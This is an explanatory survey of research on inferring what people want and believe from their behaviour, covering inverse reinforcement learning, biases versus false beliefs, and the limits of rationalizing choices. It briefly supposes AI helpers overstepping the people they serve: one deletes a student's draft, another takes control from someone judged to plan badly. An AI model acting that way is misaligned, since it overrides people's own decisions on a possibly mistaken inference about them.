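*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one they could all be expected to choose. The exact choice would then matter little. Each person's background knowledge, including interpreters for their preferred languages, would go into a separate store of information called an *oracle*. The theory's bounds explicitly account for the oracle's influence, so a person's starting assumptions are at least visible.

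This agreement would limit what an observer could attribute to the machine, but not what they could attribute to the oracle. The paper points out that building a finite amount of background information into a new universal machine gives the same predictions without the oracle. An observer who can decide what background information an agent has therefore keeps much of the freedom that came from choosing the machine.

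## Telling false beliefs from biases when inferring what people want, from 2015

AIXI's designers decide what it is rewarded for, so an observer explaining its behaviour only has to work out what it believes. But researchers who study people often hope to find out what those people want. In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer supplies a utility function, called a *reward function*, and a program looks for the policy that collects the most reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program watches someone's actions and looks for a reward function that explains them.

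To infer what people want, a program needs an assumption about how they choose. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people take each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. Better actions are more likely, but people make random mistakes. If a man eats lunch at a café three days out of four and in the park on the fourth, the program estimates that the café is worth about 1.1 more to him than the park, because he chooses it three times as often and the exponential of 1.1 is about 3.

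A program that infers what someone wants from his behaviour usually assumes that he knows the relevant facts. In an essay, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes he knew it was closed will infer that he wanted a walk. They also imagine someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or like its side effects.

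Anyone who wants to help him needs to know which it is. We should tell him if he is mistaken about the drug, but perhaps leave him alone if he likes the side effects. A smoker who already knows the risks and wishes he could stop might instead prefer help keeping cigarettes out of the house.

### One walk to a doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to infer people's wants, false beliefs and temptations together. In one of their scenarios, Alice walks across a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started. She should have gone to that branch if she wanted a doughnut, or carried on to the café if she preferred to eat there.

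Temptation would explain her path. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at the café at 20, and that the closer branch of the doughnut shop is four steps from her starting point, the other branch five and the café seven. At the start, the café is worth 20/8 = 2.5 to her, the closer branch 2 and the other branch about 1.7, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth its full 10, while the café, two steps further on, is worth only 20/3, or about 6.7, so she goes in. Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee this change. A *sophisticated* agent with the same preferences would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop.

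A false belief would also explain it. Perhaps Alice wanted a doughnut all along and didn't know that the closer branch was open. When Evans and colleagues asked people about a similar path, one wrote, "He did not know there was a closer location".

The best way to help Alice depends on which explanation is right. If she didn't know about the closer branch, we can shorten her walk by telling her about it. If she was trying to reach the café, telling her would add a second temptation, and she would be better off with a route that avoids both branches.

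Evans and colleagues' program considers many possible Alices, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they think are open, whether and how strongly they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how much random noise affects their choices. Each of these has a uniform prior over a limited range, and the program updates on Alice's path by Bayes' rule. The layout of the streets and the form of the discounting are fixed. With the numbers above, the temptation explanation works only if the café is worth between 16 and 30, because below 16 she would set out for the closer branch and above 30 she would walk past the second branch.

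Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. When 120 people were told that Alice knew all about the restaurants, and had seen her go to the café twice before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of her path. In another experiment, people without this information wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three most plausible explanations matched theirs. The program ranked temptation lower because temptation explains the path only for a narrow range of values.

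In a third experiment, 50 judges saw someone eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges said the same. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points on that figure, so it doesn't rule out an even split. Still, many judges didn't simply count visits. But these experiments only test whether the program's inferences about Alice match people's. She has no real preferences to check the answers against, and the judges might share a mistake.

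### Players who misjudge the spacecraft

The program used to study Alice can find only the kinds of error built into it, and has to treat any others as noise. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, propose a more general explanation, that people choose almost optimally given their beliefs about the *dynamics*, the way their actions change the world. A driver who skids on ice may have steered well for a dry road. If we can infer the dynamics he believes in, we can work out what he was trying to do and help him do it.

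Suppose a man presses the left arrow key and his character moves left. He may want to go left, or he may want to go right and have the keys mixed up. If we have asked him to go right, only the second explanation remains. Reddy and colleagues therefore start with *known tasks*, for which they know the reward function, and look for the beliefs about the dynamics that make the person's actions most likely. They assume the person is Boltzmann-rational, and they calculate the value of each action from the dynamics the person believes in.

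Watching someone do one known task is not enough to identify their beliefs. A man who believes that every key takes him straight to the target might press any key, so that belief fits whatever he does. If we also ask him to go left and he presses the right arrow, a single belief has to explain both choices, and the belief that the keys are swapped does so easily. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user with scrambled keys on a grid of 49 squares and found that the inferred beliefs became more accurate with more targets.

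They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags at one of nine possible sites. Each person made 45 attempts without help and 45 with it. Seven numbers, such as engine power and game speed, controlled the physics. The program searched 100 random settings of these numbers for the ones under which people's unaided play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered most, and people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

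To help a player, the program worked out where the player would expect each key press to take the spacecraft in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster came closest to doing that in the real one. Players then landed successfully much more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics are useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed in them. Someone who knew the true speed but couldn't react quickly enough would also play as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help that player too. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to reason about.

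The inference was possible because the players' goals were known and their beliefs were restricted to 100 versions of the same game. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known goals, but that in practice not knowing the goals usually makes it too hard to find the right dynamics. In their tests, an existing method that infers rewards and believed dynamics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

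### Whether to list the biases

Psychologists have described hundreds of biases, and nobody thinks the list is complete. An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what someone wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because he underestimated the work. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that inference to help him might delete his draft so that he could write it again.

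If we treat mistakes as false beliefs, we don't have to choose from a list of biases. The same kind of explanation covers the student, the driver on ice and the man with the swapped keys. It also lets us correct for the mistake, because we can calculate what each of them would do if he knew the facts.

However, some people act against their own interests while knowing the facts. Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman with nine days to finish a tedious task she cares about. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. She puts it off until the last day. Given her first six days of delay, a program that assumes rational choice with random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does. An observer could instead suppose that she falsely believes the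 task will be easier tomorrow, but telling her it won't be might not get her started.

A list of biases also draws on outside evidence. Psychologists have measured hyperbolic discounting in many other tasks, which limits the shape an observer can assume it takes in a particular person. An observer who can attribute any false belief to that person has no such limit.

Knowing about a person's bias can even make it easier to infer what they want. *Human irrationality (2021)* describes a choice between two prizes near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger prize, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference.

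Biases and false beliefs each explain part of people's behaviour, and many biases are partly false beliefs. A naive hyperbolic discounter, for example, is impatient and also has a false belief about what she will do later.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about a person's wants without assuming anything about how rational she is. They used the term *planner* for a function that takes a reward function (what the person wants) and gives a policy (how she behaves). A perfectly rational planner gives the best policy for any reward function, while a human planner includes the person's biases and limitations. The observer's task is to split a policy into a planner and a reward function.

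They give the observer perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. No real observer could know this much. They place no restrictions on the planner or the reward function, so any reward function fits any policy, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever her barometer falls. She may want to stay dry, to get wet or to become a concert pianist, if her planner would make her carry the umbrella in every case.

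In Zambrano's theorem, the observer had to find utilities and beliefs that made the behaviour optimal. Here the behaviour doesn't have to be optimal, so the observer can explain any behaviour with any reward function by changing the planner to fit. A helper who knows nothing else can't limit the possible loss much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

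We might expect simplicity to solve this problem, since a planner made to fit one woman's behaviour seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as the usual universal prior does. They show that three absurd explanations, which they call *degenerate* pairs, are very simple:

- The woman wants nothing, and her planner is a rule that lists what she does.
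- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is rewarded only for doing exactly what she does.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is penalized only for doing exactly what she does.

Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each degenerate pair consists of that program and a few extra instructions. If that program is 10,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 20, a degenerate pair needs at most 10,020 bits, which is close to the minimum.

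A fourth explanation is more worrying. It reverses both parts of the sensible pair, in which the woman wants to stay dry and plans fairly well. Now she wants to get wet but plans so badly that she usually does the opposite of what she should. The two pairs differ in length by only a few bits, but a helper who believed the reversed one would take her umbrella away.

Requiring the explanation to run quickly on a computer doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex also fails, because an explanation could use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

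### How strong the argument from simplicity is

The result depends on the language used to write the descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages the sensible pair could have a one-character name and every other pair a very long one. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function or finding the largest number in a list can be described briefly. Most ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. But as with universal priors, nobody has found a way to determine which language is right.

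A difference of a few bits can also matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. If the shortest program for the woman's behaviour happened to use the sensible pair, the prior could still favour that pair over the degenerate ones by a wide margin. Its advantage over the reversed pair would be smaller. If reversing both parts adds five bits, the sensible pair gets only 32 times as much weight, and the reversed pair could come out ahead in a language where finding the smallest number takes a shorter program than finding the largest.

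The conclusion therefore also requires the sensible pair to be much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. A sensible account of a person must include how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so judging what is rational seems to add information that is not in the behaviour.

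This shows that the sensible pair contains a lot of information, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. The conjecture still seems likely, because there is no obvious reason why the shortest description of what a brain does should divide neatly into wants and planning.

### Beliefs inside the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the limitations of the planner. In their scheme, a planner is defined only by the policies it gives, so the two women who read their barometers backwards, one from a false belief and one from a bias, can have the same planner and the same reward function. To tell them apart, we have to split the planner further, into what each woman believes and how she uses her beliefs.

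Armstrong and Mindermann don't do this, but much of their argument still applies. In one degenerate explanation, her beliefs are true, but she follows a rule that produces her behaviour whatever she believes. In another, she reasons perfectly but believes she will be punished for departing from her usual behaviour, as in the dogmatic prior. Both explanations are about as short as a description of her behaviour. The two women with their barometers correspond to the reversed pair, and are a simple case of Molavi's equivalence between false models and biased updating.

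Preferring simpler explanations helps the observer more when they see many kinds of behaviour. Suppose the woman also owns a thermometer and a rain gauge and reads both correctly. A single false belief about barometers is then a simpler explanation than a habit of updating backwards with an exception for every other instrument. If she reads all her instruments backwards, a general habit is simpler than a separate false belief about each one. But she might instead have one general false belief, that manufacturers label every instrument the wrong way round, which is about as simple as the habit. Simplicity can therefore favour one general explanation over several separate ones without settling whether the general explanation is a belief or a bias.

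Mistakes usually have smaller consequences here, because a helper who confuses a belief with a bias still knows that the woman wants to stay dry. It may give her information she doesn't need, or fail to give her information she does. One serious risk is that a helper may feel entitled to overrule a person it considers irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that only tries to maximize a person's inferred reward gains by taking control away from her whenever she plans badly. If she is only misinformed, she can make her own decision once she has the facts.

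### Telling her the truth

An obvious test is to correct the supposed false belief and see whether the behaviour changes. The woman who carries her umbrella only when the barometer is steady still has a prior of 0.3 for rain and a threshold of one-third for carrying the umbrella. We tell her the barometer's true record. If she had believed the reverse and trusts us, she will start carrying the umbrella when the barometer falls. If she already knew the record but updates in the wrong direction, she should go on as before, because we have told her nothing new.

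If her behaviour changes, a false belief was probably at least part of the reason. For example, if we tell the naive Alice that she will give in when she reaches the doughnut shop, she may take the longer route. Telling her this corrects her false belief about herself, but she is still just as impatient.

It is harder to interpret a lack of change, because she might not believe us. Suppose she began with a probability of 0.05 that the barometer works as we say and 0.95 that it works the other way round. The effect of our statement depends on how much more likely she thinks we are to make it if it is true than if it is false:

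| How many times likelier she thinks we are to say it if it is true | Probability that we are right | Rain after a fall | Rain after a steady reading | When she carries the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.59 | Steady |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.40 | Steady |
| 99 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Falling |

In the second row, she trusts us a lot and her beliefs change substantially, but she carries the umbrella on the same days. An observer who saw only the umbrella might conclude that she is biased, while one who wanted to defend her rationality could choose either of the first two rows after seeing what she did.

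We could send a second person to tell her the same thing. If she trusts this person as much as she trusts us in the second row, and thinks we haven't spoken to each other, her probability that the barometer works as we say rises to 0.81 and she changes her behaviour. If she doesn't change it, the observer can add that she thinks the second person is repeating what we said. Each new test makes the explanation longer and stranger, but an observer who can choose any prior can always add another suspicion. Armstrong and Mindermann had already assumed that the observer knows the woman's whole policy, which includes what she does after hearing each possible message.

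They mention a similar test in an example about wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She calls. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he holds those two cards. We could tell which by watching what she does when she knows his hand is weaker, because she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted to please him. They accept that this would work with a human Alice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people think.

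The test is informative if the observer decides beforehand how much the woman trusts him. He could find out by telling her other things, such as bus times, and seeing whether she acts on them. If she accepts his word about everything except barometers, he has to explain the exception. He could also let her check the barometer against the weather herself, so that she doesn't have to trust anyone.

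### What an observer has to assume

To infer what people want, an observer needs assumptions about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and an observer can't learn them from behaviour alone. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with data, will be enough.

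We could look at how a person reaches a decision. If Alice were a computer program, we could see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. But we would have to know what its variables stood for. Names in the code such as "card estimate" might be misleading, and a human brain doesn't have such names.

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Lewis required, among other things, that the beliefs we attribute to Karl be reasonable given the evidence Karl has had during his life. An observer therefore can't choose whatever beliefs fit the behaviour, because the observer also has to explain how Karl could have come by them.

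Suppose the woman with the barometer has compared it with the weather on ten days, and on eight of them it fell before rain or stayed steady before dry weather. Each of these eight days multiplies the odds that the barometer works normally by four, and each of the other two divides them by four, so together the ten days multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. To go on carrying the umbrella only on steady days, she must have started with odds of more than 5,000 to 1 against the barometer working normally. Unless she had a good reason for this, Lewis's requirement excludes the false belief and makes a bias more likely. But if she bought the barometer yesterday from someone who told her that it falls before dry weather, the same belief is reasonable.

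To apply the requirement, we have to know what evidence a person has had. The requirement also doesn't settle which priors are reasonable, and this matters most when her own choices keep her from getting evidence. An agent with a dogmatic prior updates correctly on everything it sees, so we can object only to its prior.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from data, with as few assumptions as possible. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through small mazes with rewards in some of the squares. Some were rational and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind came in a version with random noise and one without. They trained a neural network to learn how these people turned rewards into actions. They assumed that each person plans the same way in every maze, and added one of two further assumptions.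 Either they gave the program the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes, or the program started from a rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

They then measured how much of the possible reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the rewards that the program had inferred. They also tested how well the program predicted people's actions when the walls of the maze moved:

| How the program models planning | Reward collected, average for all 12 kinds of people | Reward collected, rational person without noise | Actions predicted, rational person without noise |
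|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assuming near-rationality | 72% | 98% | 26% |
| Network trained to be rational | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained to be rational with noise | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network that starts rational, then learns | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Network that learns with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 72% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. With nothing to tie the planner to rationality, the program predicted the rational person's actions better than any other but learned almost nothing about what that person wanted. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point with the example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring work predicts 99 per cent of her actions correctly.

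Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues thought this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. The exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward for a rational person. They recommend combining data with what psychologists know about biases. The exact calculation's advantage depends on people acting without noise. For a noisy but otherwise rational person, it recovered only 9 per cent, while the networks that learned the planner recovered about 91 per cent. These results all come from simulations, and real people may plan differently in different tasks.

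### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Each of these proposals adds an assumption about behaviour that will be only approximately true, so it matters how much an error in that assumption affects the preferences inferred. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives exact conditions for the kinds of error that each of the standard models of behaviour can tolerate. The models are perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximization, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a mild mistake about how people choose can lead to a very large mistake about what they want.

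For example, suppose a woman's rewards lose 2 per cent of their value for each day she has to wait, but an observer assumes they lose 1 per cent. She is indifferent between a reward of 1 today and another in 100 days. The later reward must be worth about 7.5 to her when it arrives, but the observer thinks it is worth 2.7. If the wait is 500 days, the observer underestimates the later reward by a factor of 160.

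A mistake about her beliefs has the same effect. If she pays 2 for a lottery ticket because she thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, the prize is worth at least 2,000 to her. An observer who assumes she knows the true chance, 1 in 10,000, will conclude that the prize is worth at least 20,000 to her. He could avoid this error by first asking her what she thinks the chance is.

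## What behaviour still cannot be rationalized and which beliefs can be recovered, 2019–2026

An observer who has to infer both wants and beliefs needs assumptions about both. If he already knows what someone wants, he can ask which of her actions no belief could explain. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025; first draft 2019) studies this question. The observer knows a person's utility function and sees one sequence of her actions. He may attribute to her any prior and any evidence arriving between actions. Her utility can depend on the whole sequence, whereas in Zambrano's theorem the utility of carrying an umbrella on one day did not depend on the choices made on other days.

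### Investing and then pulling back

Suppose a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she completes both, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invest, then pull back | −1 | −1 |
| Invest twice | 2 | −2 |

She invests in the first round and pulls back before the second. Both decisions may have been right when she made them, even though together they lose 1 whatever the conditions and look like incompetence. She may have started with even odds on good conditions and expected to learn the truth after the first round. Starting was then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 to her. When the news was bad, pulling back limited her loss to 1 instead of 2.

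De Oliveira and Lamba's other example is a firm that must choose between two technologies. The better one will pay 5 and the other 3, but the firm doesn't know which is which. It can wait before choosing, but waiting multiplies the payoff by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.7, the firm can get at most 3.5 by waiting, even if it learns which technology is better. Choosing by coin toss now would give it 4 on average, whichever technology is better. So no belief about the technologies, or about what it might learn, can explain why it waits.

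Waiting makes sense only if the factor is at least 4/5, because otherwise the firm would get less than 4 by waiting. If the factor is that high, a firm that has an even prior and expects to learn the truth is right to wait. An observer who sees a firm wait can infer that delay reduces its payoff by no more than a fifth, without knowing anything about its beliefs.

### One rule that works for every kind of information

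De Oliveira and Lamba use a single *deviation rule* to show that no belief explains a sequence of actions, which avoids checking every prior and every way evidence might arrive. The rule assigns a replacement, which may be random, to each sequence of actions the agent might otherwise have taken. At each step, the replacement can depend only on what she would have done up to that step, because she may not yet know what she would do later.

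Their theorem is that a sequence cannot be rationalized exactly when some deviation rule meets two conditions:

1. Someone who would have followed the sequence does strictly better under the rule in every state.
2. Someone who would have followed any other sequence does no worse under the rule in any state.

The rule for the firm is to toss a coin now instead of waiting, and otherwise to change nothing. This rule meets both conditions when the discount factor is below 4/5.

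No deviation rule meets the conditions for the chief executive, so all three of her possible sequences can be rationalized. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" isn't a deviation rule, because she doesn't know at the start that she will pull back. "Never invest" is a deviation rule, but it fails the second condition, since it leaves someone who would have invested twice in good conditions 2 worse off.

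One direction of the proof is short. If a rule meets both conditions, an agent can apply it to her own plan whatever evidence she receives. Doing so never makes her worse off, and it makes her better off whenever she would have followed the sequence in question. A plan that sometimes leads to that sequence therefore can't have been optimal.

The proof of the other direction first replaces each piece of evidence with a recommendation to take the action it would have led to. An agent who acted optimally should be willing to follow these recommendations. If no evidence rationalizes the sequence, then for any way of making recommendations that sometimes produces the sequence, the agent can gain by following some deviation rule. A result about linear inequalities then provides a single rule that works against every such way of making recommendations. When the agent chooses only once, the theorem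 reduces to Pearce's lemma.

A computer can look for the rule by solving a linear program, a standard optimization problem. The answer depends on the agent's utility function, including its attitude to risk. If the firm's discount factor is 0.78, it gets 3.9 by waiting and then choosing correctly. A firm that cares only about average profit should toss a coin instead of waiting. A firm whose utility is the logarithm of its profit values the coin toss at no more than a guaranteed 3.87, so it may prefer to wait. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater risk aversion never reduces the set of sequences an observer can rationalize.

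The theorem doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true. If the firm's discount factor is 0.7, it has no reason to wait, however optimistic it is about what it will learn. This makes the test robust but limits what it can exclude. De Oliveira and Lamba describe a similar difficulty in work by Taubinsky and Strack on people whose preferences seem to change over time. In a two-period problem, only a complete reversal of choices rules out stable preferences.

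### What a population of choices adds

One chief executive who invests and then pulls back may have been unlucky, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation when most of them do it. Suppose many chief executives face the same decision, and a share *x* of them invest and then pull back, losing 1 each. The rest earn at most 2 each, by investing twice in good conditions, so the average profit is at most −*x* + 2(1 − *x*). If *x* is more than 2/3, this is negative, and they would have done better on average by never investing.

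A share of exactly 2/3 is possible. Suppose conditions are good half the time, and after the first round an encouraging report arrives in two-thirds of the good cases and none of the bad ones. Someone who gets no report thinks there is a 1/4 chance that conditions are good. On average, she would lose 1 whether she invested again or pulled back. Two-thirds of the group get no report and may pull back, and the average profit across the group is zero.

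The same reasoning applies to employees who work too hard for their reward. Suppose a bonus is worth 1.5, each round of effort costs 1, and an easy task needs one round while a hard one needs two. Working two rounds loses 0.5 overall. An employee may still do both, because she learns only after the first that the task is hard, and by then one more round earns her the whole bonus. But at most half of a rational group can end up working two rounds, since the others gain at most 0.5 each.

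These limits assume that people are right about how their evidence arises. If every chief executive started out thinking good and bad conditions were equally likely, but conditions were always bad, all of them could invest, learn the truth and pull back while reasoning correctly from a false belief. As with Benoît and Dubra's limit on drivers' self-ratings, a group that exceeds two-thirds may be reasoning badly or may only be wrong about how its evidence arises.

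People must also receive their evidence independently. If all the projects depend on the same economy, a single piece of bad news could make every chief executive pull back at once. De Oliveira and Lamba note that in such cases the observer can rely only on the theorem about single sequences.

The test is stricter when the observer has records of the conditions as well as the actions. The observer then checks whether any deviation rule would have raised the average payoff. Suppose 50 chief executives out of 100 pull back and 50 invest twice, which is within the limit, but the observer learns from the records that only 30 of the 50 who invested twice met good conditions. Those 50 made 30 × 2 − 20 × 2 = 20, while the others lost 50. The 100 executives lost 30 in total, so on average they would have done better not to invest.

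Caplin and Martin published a test of this kind for single decisions in 2015. As de Oliveira and Lamba describe it, the test checks whether someone could gain by systematically replacing one action with another. Take the woman who carries her umbrella only when the barometer is steady, and count each day of carrying it as a loss of 1 and each day of getting wet as a loss of 3. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, she carries the umbrella on 62 days, 6 of them rainy. Her loss on those days is 62, but it would have been 18 if she had left the umbrella at home. She leaves it at home on the other 38 days and gets wet on 24 of them, for a loss of 72, when carrying it would have meant a loss of 38.

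An observer can work this out without knowing that she owns a barometer. He learns that she is misusing or misunderstanding some evidence, but he can't tell a bias from a false belief.

### When actions bring evidence

De Oliveira and Lamba assume that the same evidence arrives whatever the agent does, but people often act in order to learn something. Suppose the firm can pay 0.5 for a trial before it chooses a technology, with no delay. If the same evidence would arrive without the trial, paying for it is a waste, because the firm could skip it, make the same choices and save 0.5 in every state. If the trial itself reveals the better technology, a firm with an even prior expects 4.5 from paying for it and 4 from choosing blindly. A trial costing more than 1 would still be impossible to justify, because choosing by coin toss would be better than paying for perfect information.

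In *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, Makris and Renou (2021) extend de Oliveira and Lamba's theorem to cases where evidence depends on past actions, and also allow for several players. They imagine a mediator who knows everything that has happened and recommends an action to each player at every step, then work out which recommendations the players would be willing to follow.

In one of their examples, one player chooses top or bottom and another then chooses left or right. If the second player learns nothing about the first player's choice, only bottom and right are possible. If he sees it, the players can reach top and left, which is better for both. An observer who saw top and left could therefore explain it by what the second player knew about the first player's choice.

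De Oliveira and Lamba say their two results about populations have not yet been extended in this way. They also describe work by Deb and Renou on several agents who learn together, which yields testable predictions about discrimination and committee voting even from limited data.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

These tests check whether at least one belief fits the behaviour. To predict what an agent will do next, an observer has to know which belief it holds. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an observer can use an AI system's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new environment.

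They assume that the system acts as if guided by a *world model*, which represents cause and effect, and that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility under this model. The observer knows the utility function and has seen the results of every available action in the old environment. They also assume the system is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each action there.

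Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | No | Yes |
| 2 | High | No | Yes |
| 3 | High | Yes | No |
| 4 | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | High | No | No |

The AI has learned how often patients recover on each treatment, and how this varies with blood pressure. Now suppose it has to treat patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. For the other three types, the old data don't show what happens when their blood pressure is normal.

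Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match the old data exactly. In one, treatment B would now cure 80 per cent of patients and treatment A 20 per cent. In the other, A would cure 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. An AI would have behaved identically in the past with either model, but would now choose a different treatment depending on which it had.

Past behaviour still limits what the AI can believe. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 per cent of patients. B cures all of them and A cures half of them, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. The AI could believe that only A cures the remaining 60 per cent, or that only B does, so it can put B's overall advantage anywhere between −40 and 80 points.

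By their main theorem, the observer in this simple case can rule out a treatment exactly when its best possible result is worse than another treatment's worst possible result. If a share *q* of patients have normal blood pressure anyway, and the recovery rates among them are as above, B cures at least *q* of all patients and A cures at most 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*), so the observer can rule out A if *q* is more than 2/3. He can predict more when the new environment is more familiar.

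The bounds depend heavily on the assumption of grounding, under which the observer takes the AI's beliefs about the old environment to be true. The bounds apply to what it believes about the new one. Grounding excludes the woman's false belief about her barometer and AIXI's dogmatic prior, which is wrong about a lever the agent never pulls. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose probabilities may be slightly wrong. With an allowed error of 0.1, on one measure of the distance between probabilities, they estimate that the range for B's advantage widens to between −55 and 88 points.

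The AI might also be pursuing something other than the recovery rates the observer recorded. If he knows nothing about how its goal relates to those rates, he can't rule out any treatment. This is a version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found when neither an agent's wants nor the way it plans is known.

Some beliefs cannot be recovered from behaviour even if all the assumptions hold. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules nothing out. Some beliefs about fairness cannot be recovered either. Bellot and colleagues show that the AI's behaviour is always consistent with its believing that a patient would have done no better or worse as a member of another group. An observer can therefore never establish that the AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

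Beliefs about harm are less free to vary. Treatment B harms a patient if she would have recovered on treatment A but doesn't recover on B. If A cures 40 per cent of patients and B fails to cure 40 per cent, the AI could believe, from these overall rates alone, that B harms anywhere from none to 40 per cent of patients. No data can settle the share directly, because no patient receives both treatments at once.

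### Reading probabilities from competent choices

Grounding assumes that an agent's beliefs about a familiar environment are true. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start instead from what the agent can achieve. They prove that if an agent is good at achieving enough goals that take many steps, an observer can use its choices alone to work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

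Imagine a robot in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then open the door at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or press a red button and then open the door more than *k* times in 20 pushes. The robot has to press a button before it starts pushing, so its choice depends on which result is more likely.

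| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | Red |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Red |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | Green |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at 6. The observer divides 6 by 20 and gets 0.3, the true probability. He can repeat this for other actions and places to build a model of the whole environment. The method resembles Savage's, but uses counts of door openings where Savage used lists of coin tosses.

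The observer's estimate is still close even if the robot isn't perfect. Suppose we know only that the robot achieves every goal at least 60 per cent as often as the best possible robot would. It might then press either button when *k* is 5 or 6, since the less likely result is still more than 60 per cent as likely as the other. But it can't press the wrong button when *k* is 4 or 7.

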